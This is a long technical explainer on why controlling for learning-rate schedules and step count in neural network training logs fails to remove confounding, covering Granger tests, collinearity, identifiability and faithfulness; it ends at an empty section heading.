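# Why conditioning on deterministic schedules and step count fails to remove confounding in training logs

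## Training logs, learning-rate schedules and the conditional Granger test

A training log records measurements taken while a neural network trains, with one row per step. The columns usually include the loss (a measure of the network's error, which training reduces), the size of the gradient and the size of the weights. Researchers compare these columns to work out what drives training, for instance whether a jump in gradient size causes a jump in loss a few steps later. But almost every column changes over time. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, follows a schedule that the experimenter chose before training began, and several other processes also vary with the step count. Two metrics can therefore move together even if neither affects the other.

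Analysts often control for the learning rate or the step count to guard against confounding. Both are exact functions of time. Controlling for them removes some false associations but leaves others, partly because of the algebra of regression and partly because a single training run provides little information.

### How a log comes about

Training repeats one cycle. At step $t$ the software draws a small batch of examples, computes the network's loss on that batch, and computes the gradient $g_t$, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The optimizer then moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient. In plain gradient descent the update is

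$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient by running averages of earlier gradients, so they carry a memory from one step to the next. The step count $t$ is the number of updates made so far. A run is one complete training of a model; two runs may share a schedule and differ in random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the data.

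The loss and the gradient norm in row $t$ both come from the weights $\theta_{t-1}$ and the same batch, before the update that uses the learning rate $\eta_t$, so $\eta_t$ first affects them in row $t+1$. An unusually hard batch will often raise both in the same row without either affecting the other.

Real logs show how strong the common time pattern can be. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the large language model of the same name, describes loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms throughout pretraining. The developers flagged a loss spike wherever the standardized deviation from a rolling median exceeded 5, and the great majority of spikes fell in the first 40 per cent of training. Spikes aside, the gradient norm rose gradually until about halfway through training and then declined, so it would correlate with any other column that peaked mid-training.

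### Learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule is the rule, fixed before training, that gives the learning rate at each step. Most schedules open with warmup, a phase in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak $\eta_{\max}$, because large early steps can destabilize a network with fresh random weights. Linear warmup over $w$ steps is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{w}, \qquad t \le w .$$

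After warmup, the learning rate decays until the last step $T$. The common forms of decay below use $s = (t-w)/(T-w)$, the fraction of the decay phase completed by step $t$.

| Schedule | Learning rate for $t > w$ | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | $\tfrac12\,\eta_{\max}\,(1+\cos \pi s)$ | slow, then fast, then slow, to zero |
| Linear decay | $\eta_{\max}\,(1-s)$ | straight line to zero |
| Exponential decay | $\eta_{\max}\,e^{-\lambda (t-w)}$, with $\lambda>0$ | the same percentage cut at every step |
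| Warmup-stable-decay | $\eta_{\max}$ until step $d$, then for example $\eta_{\max}\,(T-t)/(T-d)$ | long plateau, short final descent |

Practitioners often let the cosine schedule end at a small positive learning rate instead of zero. None of these formulas depends on the loss, the gradient or anything else that happens during the run. The schedule is therefore a deterministic driver, meaning that it influences the metrics and its value is an exact function of the step count. A rule that cuts the learning rate whenever the loss stops falling would not be a deterministic driver, because the metrics would then affect the learning rate.

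One example will serve throughout. A run lasts 10,000 steps, with linear warmup over the first 1,000 steps to a peak rate of 0.001 and cosine decay to zero:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} 10^{-6}\, t, & t \le 1{,}000,\\[2pt] 0.0005\left[1+\cos\!\left(\pi\,\dfrac{t-1{,}000}{9{,}000}\right)\right], & t > 1{,}000. \end{cases}$$

The learning rate is 0.0005 at step 500, 0.001 at step 1,000, 0.0005 again at step 5,500 and about 0.00015 at step 7,750. During warmup it is an exact multiple of the step count, so the two controls are perfectly collinear. The log has a row for every step. The gradient norm is $X$, the candidate cause, and the training loss is $Y$, the candidate effect.

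### The conditional Granger test

In 1969, the econometrician Clive Granger proposed using prediction to judge whether one time series influences another. $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$ if the past of $X$ improves a forecast of $Y$ that already uses the past of $Y$. The conditional version adds control variables $Z$ to the forecasts with and without the past of $X$. In the example, $Z_{t-1}$ could contain the learning rate $\eta_{t-1}$ and the step count.

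The analyst fits two regressions. The restricted one leaves $X$ out:

$$Y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\, Y_{t-i} + d^{\top} Z_{t-1} + e_t .$$

The full one adds $q$ lags of $X$:

$$Y_t = a' + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b'_i\, Y_{t-i} + d'^{\top} Z_{t-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} c_j\, X_{t-j} + e'_t .$$

The regressions are nested, since the full one turns into the restricted one when every $c_j$ is zero, and that is the null hypothesis. Let $RSS_0$ and $RSS_1$ be the sums of squared residuals of the restricted and the full regression, $n$ the number of rows used and $k$ the number of coefficients in the full regression. The test statistic is

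$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/q}{RSS_1/(n-k)} .$$

A large $F$ means that the lags of $X$ cut the prediction error by more than $q$ irrelevant columns would be likely to.

It is easy to overestimate how much a significant result improves prediction. With five lags of each metric and the two controls, the example has $n = 9{,}995$ usable rows and $k = 13$ coefficients, and the 5 per cent threshold for $F$ is about 2.2. The lags of the gradient norm reach that threshold once they reduce the residual sum of squares by about 0.11 per cent. In a log of this length, a significant result may therefore reflect an improvement too small to notice on a plot.

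Without further assumptions, a positive result means only that the past of one series improves prediction of another, given the chosen controls and lags. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) recounts that Judea Pearl has long placed Granger causality on the lowest, associational rung of his causal hierarchy. It captures regularities in time but does not show what an intervention would do.

### What a causal reading requires

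The main threat is confounding, an association between two metrics that arises because something else drives both. A small model shows how it gets past the lags. Suppose that

$$X_t = f(t) + u_t, \qquad Y_t = g(t) + v_t,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are smooth curves and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are independent noise, so that neither metric acts on the other. A few lagged losses give only a blurred estimate of where the curve $g$ now stands, because noise sits on each of them. Lagged gradient norms contain $f$, which also depends on how far training has gone, and so they sharpen the estimate. The full regression predicts better, and with enough rows the F-test will reject the null hypothesis. In effect the gradient norm serves as a second clock. Had the analyst included the exact curve $g(t)$ among the controls, the advantage would have vanished, and this is the sound reason for wanting a time control at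 all.

The first assumption behind a causal interpretation is that the controls and the lags of $Y$ capture every common cause of $X$ and $Y$. This is a strong assumption for a training log. The weights are a common cause, since the loss and the gradient norm are both functions of them, and the lagged loss on a small batch is a poor summary of millions of weights. A lagged gradient norm can improve predictions of the loss simply because it is another noisy measurement of the weights.

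The effect must also appear at least one row after its cause, and the rows must be close enough together to capture that delay. If the software saves a row only every 200 steps, cause and effect may both fall within one interval, and the lags can no longer separate them.

The regression must also have the right form, with coefficients that stay constant over the run. Gradient descent gives a specific reason to doubt this. To first order, one update changes the loss on its own batch by

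$$\Delta L \approx -\eta_t\, \lVert g_t \rVert^2 .$$

The coefficient on the squared gradient norm is minus the learning rate. In the example, its size rises from near zero to 0.001 and falls back to zero. A regression with a single constant coefficient averages over these changes, and adding $\eta_t$ as a separate control does not help, because the learning rate multiplies the gradient term. The published critical values for $F$ also require residuals without serial correlation and, in the textbook case, stationary series. A loss curve that falls for 10,000 steps is not stationary, because its statistical behaviour changes over time.

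Finally, "the effect of the gradient norm" is well defined only for a specified intervention, which statistics cannot supply. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, is a well-defined intervention. Swapping the batch for an easier one also lowers the gradient norm, but it changes much else, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect on the loss.

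Statisticians call an effect identified when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Finer logging, or a longer run on a stretched version of the same schedule, narrows the error bars on the regression's estimates but does not make an unidentified effect identifiable.

### Granger tests on training metrics so far

Few tests of this type appear to have been published. In the most direct example, *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) ran F-tests in both directions between the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) and a spectral measure of how the weights move. Xu stacked the last $W$ weight changes into a matrix, computed its singular values, and took the ratio of the two values on either side of the boundary between coherent movement and noise. The network was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the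 log had 60 checkpoints, 200 steps apart.

| Window $W$ | Spectral ratio predicts loss | Loss predicts spectral ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $F = 3.3$, $p = 0.046$ | $F = 54.4$, $p = 1.7\times10^{-12}$ |
| 20 | $F = 11.2$, $p = 0.002$ | $F = 2.2$, $p = 0.093$ |
| 30 | $F = 3.4$, $p = 0.032$ | $F = 10.4$, $p = 0.003$ |

The dominant direction reverses between windows of 10 and 20, and both directions are significant at 30. Xu attributes the reversal to wider windows averaging over more history. That is plausible, but it counts against a causal reading, because every row of the table uses the same network and run, and only the analyst's window differs. The log also includes step 17,800, where training switched datasets and moved from a cosine schedule to a constant learning rate of 0.00003. Xu reports no control for the learning rate or the step in these tests, and a simultaneous break in both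 series at that point could by itself produce a statistical link between them. Xu cautions that about 50 checkpoints give the tests little power and that readers should treat the p-values with care.

Two papers on pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without, use the term "Granger causality" more loosely. In *To Prune or not to Prune*, Sahu, Chadda and colleagues (2023) trained small networks twice from almost identical starting weights and measured how fast each weight's two trajectories diverged over windows of 200 iterations. They then tested whether these rates of divergence Granger-cause classification accuracy. The paper gives two inconsistent rules for choosing which weights to prune. One removes weights without a Granger link to accuracy and the other removes weights that Granger-cause misclassification, so the results cannot show which rule worked.

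Two of the same authors took part in the later paper by Shah, Challa and colleagues (2024), *A Granger-Causal Perspective on Gradient Descent with Application to Pruning*. It starts from the first-order expansion given above, rewritten in terms of the change in each weight:

$$\Delta L = \sum_k \gamma_k\, (\Delta\theta_k)^2 , \qquad \gamma_k = -\frac{1}{\eta} \text{ in plain gradient descent.}$$

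The researchers let each $\gamma_k$ differ, estimated them with the lasso (a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero) and pruned the weights whose coefficient was zero. On the CIFAR-10 image task, a small network with 96.3 per cent of its weights pruned this way reached 67.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.7 per cent when they pruned about as many weights by magnitude. This result supports the pruning rule, but the method is not a Granger test in the sense used here, because the regression relates changes within the same step and does not account for what the loss's own past would have predicted. The derivation also assumes a fixed learning rate. Under the running example's schedule, the theoretical coefficient would be −1,000 at the peak and −2,000 at step 5,500, even if no weight's importance changed.

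Much of the other work that pairs Granger causality with neural networks uses a network to detect influence in outside data rather than in the network's own training logs. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, applies this approach to a simulated chaotic system and to recordings of brain activity.

Latent-state models are a related approach. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 metrics from the weights at each checkpoint, typically across 40 random seeds per task. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training moves among a few unobserved states, each with its own typical pattern of metrics. On modular addition, runs took different paths through the states, and some paths were associated with much later convergence. On CIFAR-100, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order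 and the weight norms rose at every transition, so the hidden state indicated little more than roughly how far training had progressed. The evidence on causes came from an experiment outside the model, in which removing normalization and skip connections from the image network produced differences between seeds. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 metrics to language models and selects five states.

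More often, researchers infer precedence directly from the log. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports that 14 of 15 loss spikes in one vision model came 1 to 8 iterations after the gradient spiked relative to the optimizer's running estimate of its size. The schedule hardly changes in eight steps, so it is unlikely to explain that pattern. Longer leads are harder to judge. In all 10 seeds in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), spectral entropy crossed a threshold before test accuracy rose, by 1,020 steps on average. But the entropy fell steadily throughout, and any steadily falling quantity will cross a suitably chosen threshold before a late event.

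Some studies control for time explicitly. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) correlated a measure of how differently individual examples contribute to the gradient with the gap between training and validation accuracy. The correlation was positive in all 90 of their language fine-tuning runs, and it stayed positive in 89 after linear detrending, which subtracts a fitted straight line in time from each series. Linear detrending cannot remove a curved time pattern that the two series share.

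### The causal diagram and two questions

In the running example's causal diagram, the step count determines the learning rate through the schedule, and no other arrow enters the learning rate. Past learning rates point to the current weights, because each one scaled an update, and the weights point to both the gradient norm and the loss. Other time-driven processes, such as the build-up of the optimizer's running averages, also affect both metrics, as does the data. In a modular-arithmetic experiment that varied only the order of the examples, LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, attributed about 85 per cent of the cumulative gradient norm in each epoch (one pass through the data) to that order. The disputed arrow runs from the gradient norm at earlier steps to the loss at step $t$.

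Two different questions arise from this diagram.

Question A is what effect the schedule has. Answering it would mean saying, for example, how the loss at step 6,000 would have differed if the learning rate had been half as large between steps 3,000 and 4,000.

Question B is whether $X$ affects $Y$ once the analysis accounts for the schedule. To answer it, we would need to say how the loss would have differed if clipping had held down the gradient norm over the same steps, with the schedule unchanged.

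Once we condition on step count, the log cannot show how the learning rate affects the loss, because every step has exactly one learning rate. The data therefore lack overlap, which requires that each value of the cause can occur at each value of the controls. The log does allow a comparison for the gradient norm, which varies at a given step with the batch and the seed. But that comparison is confounded by run-specific state, meaning properties of the model or optimizer that differ between runs at the same step, such as the weights. These properties affect both the gradient norm and the loss, and no function of the step count can control for them.

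## Why learning rate, warmup and step count are linearly dependent

Least squares treats each regressor as a column of numbers. In the regressions above, the intercept is a column of ones, the step count rises by one per row, and each lag of the learning rate has its own column. A column is redundant when it equals a weighted sum of the others, because removing it doesn't change what the regression can fit. The span of a set of columns is the set of all their weighted sums, and the rank is the number of columns left after removing redundant ones.

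An analyst who suspects that the learning rate has a delayed effect may control for several of its lags. Five lags, the intercept and the step count make seven columns, but their rank is two within a plateau, linear warmup or linear decay, three within an exponential decay, and four within a cosine decay.

### The rank of each schedule

For rows whose lags all fall in the same phase, we can find the rank by writing the learning rate from $j$ steps ago in terms of current values.

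On a plateau, $\eta_{t-j}$ is the same constant for every $j$. Each lag is a multiple of the intercept and adds nothing to it.

During linear warmup,

$$\eta_{t-j} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{w}(t-j) = \eta_t - j\,\frac{\eta_{\max}}{w}.$$

Each lagged learning rate is the current rate minus a constant. In the running example, the rate five steps ago is always the current rate minus 0.000005. The current rate is a multiple of $t$, so every lagged rate lies in the span of the intercept and the step count. The same holds for linear decay, where the slope is negative.

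Under exponential decay, $\eta_{t-j} = e^{\lambda j}\,\eta_t$. Every lagged learning rate is therefore a constant multiple of the current one, so the current rate and all its lags together provide only one linearly independent column.

Cosine decay takes a little trigonometry. Let $\omega = \pi/(T-w)$ and let $\tau = t-w$ count steps since the peak. Then

$$\eta_{t-j} = \tfrac12\eta_{\max}\left[\,1 + \cos(\omega j)\cos(\omega\tau) + \sin(\omega j)\sin(\omega\tau)\right].$$

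Only $\cos(\omega\tau)$ and $\sin(\omega\tau)$ vary from row to row, since $\cos(\omega j)$ and $\sin(\omega j)$ are fixed for a given lag. The intercept and one lag together have rank two, a second lag raises the rank to three, and further lags don't raise it. If the schedule ends at a small positive learning rate, the constant and the size of the cosine and sine terms change, but the span and rank stay the same.

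| Phase | Span of the intercept and five lags | Rank | Rank with the step count added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | $1$ | 1 | 2 |
| Linear warmup or decay | $1,\ t$ | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential decay | $1,\ e^{-\lambda t}$ | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine decay | $1,\ \cos\omega\tau,\ \sin\omega\tau$ | 3 | 4 |

The same rule lies behind every row of the table. Golyandina and Shlemov (2015), in *Semi-nonparametric singular spectrum analysis with projection*, relate the rank of a series' lags to its linear recurrence, a formula that computes each value as a fixed weighted sum of the $r$ values before it. The rank equals $r$, the order of the shortest such formula: 1 for an exponential, 2 for a straight line and 2 for a sine wave. Cosine decay is a sine wave plus a constant, which makes 3, and its recurrence is

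$$\eta_t = (1+2\cos\omega)\,(\eta_{t-1} - \eta_{t-2}) + \eta_{t-3}.$$

A real series obeys a linear recurrence of this kind only if it is a sum of products of polynomials, exponentials and sinusoids. Nearly all popular schedules have this form, at least piecewise, but inverse-square-root decay, $\eta_t = c/\sqrt t$, is an exception. *Hankel low-rank approximation and completion in time series analysis and forecasting* (2022), a review, notes that a matrix of lags loses rank if and only if the series obeys a linear recurrence, so the lags of an inverse-square-root schedule are independent in exact arithmetic. They are still very nearly redundant, because the rate changes so little between steps that at step 5,000 one step changes it by 0.01%.

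Over all 10,000 steps of the running example, the exact dependence no longer holds and the seven columns have rank seven, because warmup and decay follow different recurrences. But three of those seven dimensions come almost entirely from the rows for steps 1,002 to 1,004, where some lags come from warmup and others from decay. The extra lags act much like separate indicators for those three rows, and their coefficients mostly reflect whatever the loss happened to be at those steps.

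### Other names for the step count

Logs often include other columns that measure progress. With a batch of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, every step consumes 1,048,576 tokens, so the number of tokens seen is the step count times 1,048,576. The fractional epoch is the step count times the batch size, divided by the number of examples in the dataset. At a fixed batch size, both are constant multiples of the step count, so controlling for them in addition to step adds no information.

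Some runs increase the batch size partway through training. The token count is then no longer a constant multiple of the step count, but the step count still determines it exactly. A whole-number epoch column increases by one after each full pass through the data, so it never changes in a run that makes only one pass. Wall-clock time does vary randomly around a linear trend, for instance when a machine stalls, but a stall provides little information about the state of the network.

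### Persistent excitation

The same difficulty arises in system identification, which infers how a system responds to an input from records of the input and output. An input is called persistently exciting of order $n$ if no filter made of $n$ fixed weights, not all zero, reduces it to zero. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) show that this holds exactly when the $n \times n$ matrix of the input's autocorrelations is invertible, and that the order must be at least the number of parameters to estimate. In a regression of the loss on past learning rates, the order is therefore the largest number of lag coefficients that can be estimated from the schedule.

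*Parameter Convergence in Least Squares Estimation and Persistence of Excitation*, a 2016 set of slides from UC Berkeley, gives an example in which the unknown system requires an input of order four. The parameter estimates failed to converge to the true values when the input was a constant, which has order one, or a single sine wave, which has order two. They converged when the input was random noise or two sine waves of different frequencies, which together have order four. An earlier proof in the course established that the prediction error of such an algorithm converges, so accurate predictions don't show that the parameters are correct.

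These textbook definitions average over an infinitely long record, in which a decaying input would shrink to zero. *Data-Driven Active Power Flow Modeling* (2025) uses a definition more suitable for finite records such as training logs. Under it, a single input is persistently exciting of order $L$ if the matrix of its $L$ successive lags has rank $L$. A plateau and an exponential decay therefore each have order one, a linear ramp has order two and a cosine decay has order three.

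Suppose, then, that the loss responds to the last five learning rates with coefficients $d_1,\dots,d_5$. During warmup their joint contribution is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} d_j\,\eta_{t-j} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{w}\left(t\sum_j d_j - \sum_j j\,d_j\right).$$

At best, the log could determine two numbers here, the sum of the coefficients and the sum weighted by lag. The weighted sum shifts the loss by a constant, so the intercept absorbs it. The plain sum multiplies $t$, so a control for step count absorbs it, and the regression then can't estimate anything about the five coefficients.

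### Two splits with the same fit

A small case shows what this does to the estimates. Suppose that the loss falls in a straight line from 4.0 to 2.0 over warmup, and leave out the lags of both metrics to keep the arithmetic short. The fitted loss is $4 - 0.002\,t$. Because $t = 10^6\,\eta_t$ throughout warmup, any number $s$ gives an equivalent formula:

$$4 + (-0.002 + s)\,t - 10^6 s\,\eta_t .$$

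The coefficients on step count and learning rate are −0.005 and +3,000 when $s = -0.003$, and +0.001 and −3,000 when $s = 0.003$.

| Step | Learning rate | $4 - 0.005\,t + 3{,}000\,\eta_t$ | $4 + 0.001\,t - 3{,}000\,\eta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00025 | 4 − 1.25 + 0.75 = 3.5 | 4 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 4 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 | 4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 − 5 + 3 = 2.0 | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.0 |

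A higher learning rate appears to raise the loss when $s = -0.003$ and to lower it by the same amount when $s = 0.003$. Both formulas give the same fitted values at every step, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

Demographers have long faced the same problem. A person's birth cohort is the calendar year (the period) minus the person's age, so no regression can fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that raising the age and cohort slopes by any amount and lowering the period slope by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. Only the curved parts of the three effects can be separated. A learning rate in linear warmup has no curved part, so no part of its effect can be separated from that of step count.

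### What the software reports

The usual formula for the least-squares coefficients requires inverting a matrix, and redundant columns make that matrix singular, meaning it has no inverse. Most software still returns an answer by adding its own rule for choosing among the equivalent solutions.

The statistical language R drops redundant columns and reports their coefficients as NA, for "not available". According to R Documentation's *Fitter Functions for Linear Models*, the fitting routine accepts singular designs by default and judges redundancy with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$. R processes columns in the order the analyst lists them, so the column listed first keeps its coefficient.

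Other programs, including NumPy's least-squares routine, choose the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression adds a penalty on that sum, and its solution approaches the minimum-norm one as the penalty shrinks to zero. Both methods depend on the units of measurement. In raw units, the step count runs to 1,000 while the learning rate never exceeds 0.001, so a tiny coefficient on the step count changes the predictions as much as a huge one on the learning rate. Both methods therefore attribute practically all of the effect to the step count. Rescaling the two columns to the same spread makes them identical, and the effect is then split equally between them.

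| Procedure, same data | Coefficient on step count | Coefficient on learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| R, step count listed first | −0.002 | NA |
| R, learning rate listed first | NA | −2,000 |
| Minimum norm, raw units | −0.002 | −0.000000002 |
| Minimum norm, both columns rescaled | −0.001 | −1,000 |

None of these rules draws on knowledge of how networks train. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) argues that in demography, the constraint an analyst imposes changes the coefficients, so it should have a basis in theory. A variable's position in a formula provides no such basis. The NA or near-zero coefficient therefore results from a software convention and is not evidence that the learning rate has no effect.

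Some quantities are the same under every choice of rule. Okubo (2026) works out which ones for panel surveys, where being interviewed can change a person's later answers, in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*. The current date and the date of entry determine the number of interviews so far, so a linear dependence arises there too. Okubo proves that the data identify a weighted sum of the interview effects if and only if every adjustment that leaves the fit unchanged also leaves that sum unchanged.

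The same criterion works for warmup, where the adjustment raises the coefficient on the step count by 1 and lowers the coefficient on the learning rate by $10^6$. Both coefficients change, so the log identifies neither. It does identify the total slope per step, which is the coefficient on the step count plus $10^{-6}$ times the coefficient on the learning rate. The adjustment does not change this sum, which is −0.002 in every complete solution above. The experimenter fixes the schedule in advance, so anyone can work out before the run which effects the controls will leave unidentified.

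### Why the coefficient on the gradient norm survives

Linear dependence thus prevents the regression from identifying the effect of the schedule itself (question A), but the regression can still be used to study whether the gradient norm affects the loss (question B).

The adjustment that trades step count against learning rate does not change the coefficients on the lagged gradient norms, so every equivalent solution has the same $c_1,\dots,c_q$ and the same residuals. The F-test is also the same if the software counts only independent columns when computing the degrees of freedom. Counting redundant columns hardly matters with 9,995 rows, but in a log of about 50 checkpoints, such as Xu's, a few extra coefficients would visibly lower $F$.

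The general reason is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, given in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). By this theorem, the coefficient on $X$ depends on the controls only through their span, which redundant columns don't change. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) relies on this when it fits flexible time trends to climate data, because it can estimate the effects of interest accurately even when the trend coefficients are imprecise.

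In *When Can You Safely Ignore Multicollinearity?*, Allison (2012) used data on US colleges to compare graduation rates at public and private institutions. He controlled for average scores on the SAT and ACT admissions tests, which correlate above 0.9. Correlation among the predictors multiplied the variance of each test's coefficient by at least 5.26, but it multiplied the variance of the public–private coefficient, the difference he wanted to estimate, by only 1.04. He saw no need to drop either test.

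Ordinary least squares provides this protection, but a ridge penalty that covers the controls shrinks their coefficients and leaves part of the trend in the data, which the coefficient on the gradient norm can then absorb. The amount left depends on the strength of the penalty, the units of the controls and the number of duplicate columns.

Answering question B requires controls whose span contains the time trend that the two metrics share. During warmup, the intercept, the step count, the token count and any number of learning-rate lags span only straight lines. Suppose the loss follows the curve $4 - 2\sqrt{t/1{,}000}$, which falls from 4 to 2. The best straight line accounts for 96 per cent of the curve's variance and leaves a bend with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Lagged losses will absorb some of that bend, but adding more learning-rate lags won't, so a long list of controls can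 give false confidence.

The candidate cause must also vary outside that span. The gradient norm does, because it jumps from batch to batch. A weight norm that grows smoothly may vary little outside it, which would make its estimated coefficient imprecise. A momentum setting that follows its own linear schedule would not vary outside the span at all, so its coefficient would be as arbitrary as the learning rate's.

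### Exact and near collinearity

If columns are exactly collinear, the regression cannot identify their separate coefficients, even with more rows of the same kind. If they are nearly collinear, the solution is unique but imprecise. The usual measure of near collinearity is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one column's variance that the other columns explain. Allison becomes concerned when this factor exceeds 2.5.

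In the running example's cosine phase, a straight line in the step count explains 98.6 per cent of the variance of the learning rate ($R^2 = 96/\pi^4$ for any long cosine decay to zero). The variance inflation factor is 69, so the standard error of the learning-rate coefficient is about 8.3 times what it would be without the step count. The coefficient is estimated only from the cosine's shallow, S-shaped deviation from a line. Any other process with the same deviation over those 9,000 steps will appear as an effect of the learning rate.

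Including the warmup rows weakens the linear relationship between learning rate and step count. Over all 10,000 steps, a straight line explains only 66 per cent of the variance in learning rate, and the inflation factor falls to 2.9, because the rate rises during the first tenth of the run instead of falling. But using that contrast requires assuming that, learning rate aside, the loss follows the same straight line before and after the peak. Loss usually drops fastest at the start of training, and a straight line cannot fit that drop, so the estimated effect of the learning rate may include part of it.

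Rounding can also disguise exact collinearity as near collinearity. If the learning rate decays linearly from 0.001 to zero over 9,000 steps and the logging software stores it to three significant digits, the rounding errors are thousands of times larger than R's tolerance. R therefore treats the learning rate and the step count as independent columns and reports a coefficient for each, instead of returning NA for one of them. The coefficient on the learning rate then depends only on rounding error, and its standard error is about a thousand times what it would be if the analyst left out the step count.

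## Why a test can report no effect of a learning rate that has one

So far the learning rate has been a control. An analyst interested in the schedule itself (question A) would instead treat the learning rate as the candidate cause. The lagged learning rate then becomes $X$ in the conditional Granger test, the loss remains $Y$, and the step count is the control. The learning rate does affect the loss, since at a rate of zero the weights would never change. Yet in the warmup rows of the running example, this test gives $F = 0$ and a p-value of 1.

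The lagged rate, $\eta_{t-1} = 10^{-6}(t-1)$, is a linear combination of the intercept and the step count, which are already in the regression. Adding it leaves the residuals unchanged, so $RSS_0 = RSS_1$ and the numerator of $F$ is zero. This happens for every possible loss curve, whatever the learning rate's effect, so the test has no power and a p-value of 1 is no evidence that the effect is absent. Software that counts only linearly independent columns has nothing to test and returns a missing value, which is less likely to mislead.

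On a curved schedule, the outcome depends on how flexibly the analyst controls for time. In the cosine phase, adding the square and cube of the step count to the straight line cuts the unexplained share of the learning rate's variance from 1.4 per cent to about 0.0015 per cent, and the variance inflation factor rises from 69 to about 65,000. A control that allows any function of the step count leaves nothing. In the language of information theory,

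$$I(\eta_{t-1};\, Y_t \mid t,\ \text{past of } Y)\ \le\ H(\eta_{t-1} \mid t)\ =\ 0 .$$

The left side is the information that the learning rate adds about the loss once the step count and past losses are known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the learning rate at a known step, which is zero because the schedule is deterministic.

### Deterministic series in Granger's definition

The zero follows from Granger's definition, so a better regression would not change it. If the forecaster may use everything known at step $t-1$, that includes the step count. A fixed schedule is an exact function of the step count, so it cannot improve a forecast that already makes full use of the count, and therefore cannot Granger-cause anything.

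Omitting the step count does not fix the test. The learning rate can then improve the forecast just by adding information about how far training has progressed, as the gradient norm did earlier. During warmup, the token count would improve the forecast by exactly as much, even though counting tokens does not change the weights. An analyst can therefore get a positive result by omitting the step count and a null result by including it, whether or not the learning rate has an effect.

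The definition also prevents a deterministic series from having causes other than its own past. The recurrence for cosine decay computes each learning rate exactly from the previous three, so no other series can improve the forecast. The conclusion that nothing else caused the schedule happens to be correct for the metrics of the same run, because the experimenter fixed the schedule in advance. But if an engineer lengthened the warmup because the previous run had diverged, the loss from that run influenced the schedule, and no Granger test on the new log could detect it.

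### Faithfulness

A Granger test examines one candidate cause at a time. Other methods try to recover a whole causal graph from many conditional independence tests, which check whether one variable still helps to predict another once certain others are known. To infer the graph's arrows from the test results, these methods rely on two assumptions, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) defines as converses of each other.

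Under the causal Markov condition, every separation in the true graph implies an independence in the data. In a chain $A \to B \to C$, $B$ separates the two ends, so $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph. A weaker version, adjacency faithfulness, requires only that two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent no matter which other variables the analyst conditions on. Without some such assumption, an algorithm could not infer from an independence that two variables have no arrow between them.

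Contraceptive pills are a textbook example of a faithfulness violation. They may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill and thrombosis are independent even though arrows connect them in the causal graph. Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that, in linear-Gaussian and discrete systems without hidden common causes, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so a random draw would almost never produce them. They add that near-violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

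Neither point helps with a schedule. The violation there requires the learning rate to have no random variation at a given step. The experimenter deliberately put the system in this exceptional set by writing the schedule, whereas randomly drawn parameters would fall in it only by coincidence. The system stays in that set even if the peak rate, the length of warmup or the strength of the learning rate's effect changes.

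### How the PC algorithm loses both links

The PC algorithm is a standard way to build a graph from independence tests. It starts with a link between every pair of variables. It then deletes the link between two variables if they are independent, first with no conditioning, then given one neighbour, two neighbours and so on. When it can delete no more links, it works out the direction of as many of the remaining ones as possible.

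The chain $X \to Y \to Z$, with $Y = f(X)$ exactly, shows how determinism defeats this procedure. $Z$ depends on $Y$ and on some noise of its own. With no conditioning, all three variables are dependent, so all three links survive the first round. In the next round, two of the tests find an independence:

- $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, because $Y$ separates them in the graph. PC deletes the link between $X$ and $Z$, correctly.
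- $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$, because $Y$ is constant once $X$ is known and a constant cannot vary with anything. PC deletes the link between $Y$ and $Z$, although $Y$ is the direct cause of $Z$.

The order of these tests doesn't matter, because the link between $X$ and $Y$ survives and keeps each available as a control for the other. $Z$ ends up with no links. By the Markov condition, this graph implies that $Z$ is independent of $X$ and $Y$, but the first round of tests already showed that it isn't. An analyst can therefore tell that something went wrong by comparing the finished graph with the raw correlations.

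### Step count, learning rate and loss

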